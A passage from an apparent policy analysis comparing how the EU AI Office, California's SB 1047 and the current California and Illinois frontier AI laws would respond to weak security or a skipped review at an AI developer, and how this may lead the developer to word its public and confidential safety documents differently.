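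| AI Office | Open: changes likely, fine possible | Open: may depend on whether the act covers unreleased models | Open, but negligence is easier to prove | $600 million |

If a developer has kept its promises but its security is weak, only the AI Office can act before a theft. SB 1047 would have given California's Attorney General a similar power, through a court order. Under their states' current frontier AI laws, the attorneys general of California and Illinois can act only if the developer has broken a promise or made a false statement.

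Even without a theft, both could sue for up to $1 million if the developer had skipped the April review. SB 1047 would normally have allowed no fine in that case, and the AI Office would have little reason to pursue a company that still met the Code's six-month minimum. The state laws can therefore allow early action on a small lapse but none on a large weakness that the developer never promised to fix.

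This gives the developer a reason to word its documents differently for different readers. If it added foreign intelligence services to the attackers covered by its published framework, the security firm's warning in Case A could become evidence of a violation in both states. But if it left them out of its Security Goal, the AI Office could object that the goal was too modest. The developer's lawyers might well advise it to promise more in its confidential report to the AI Office than on its website.
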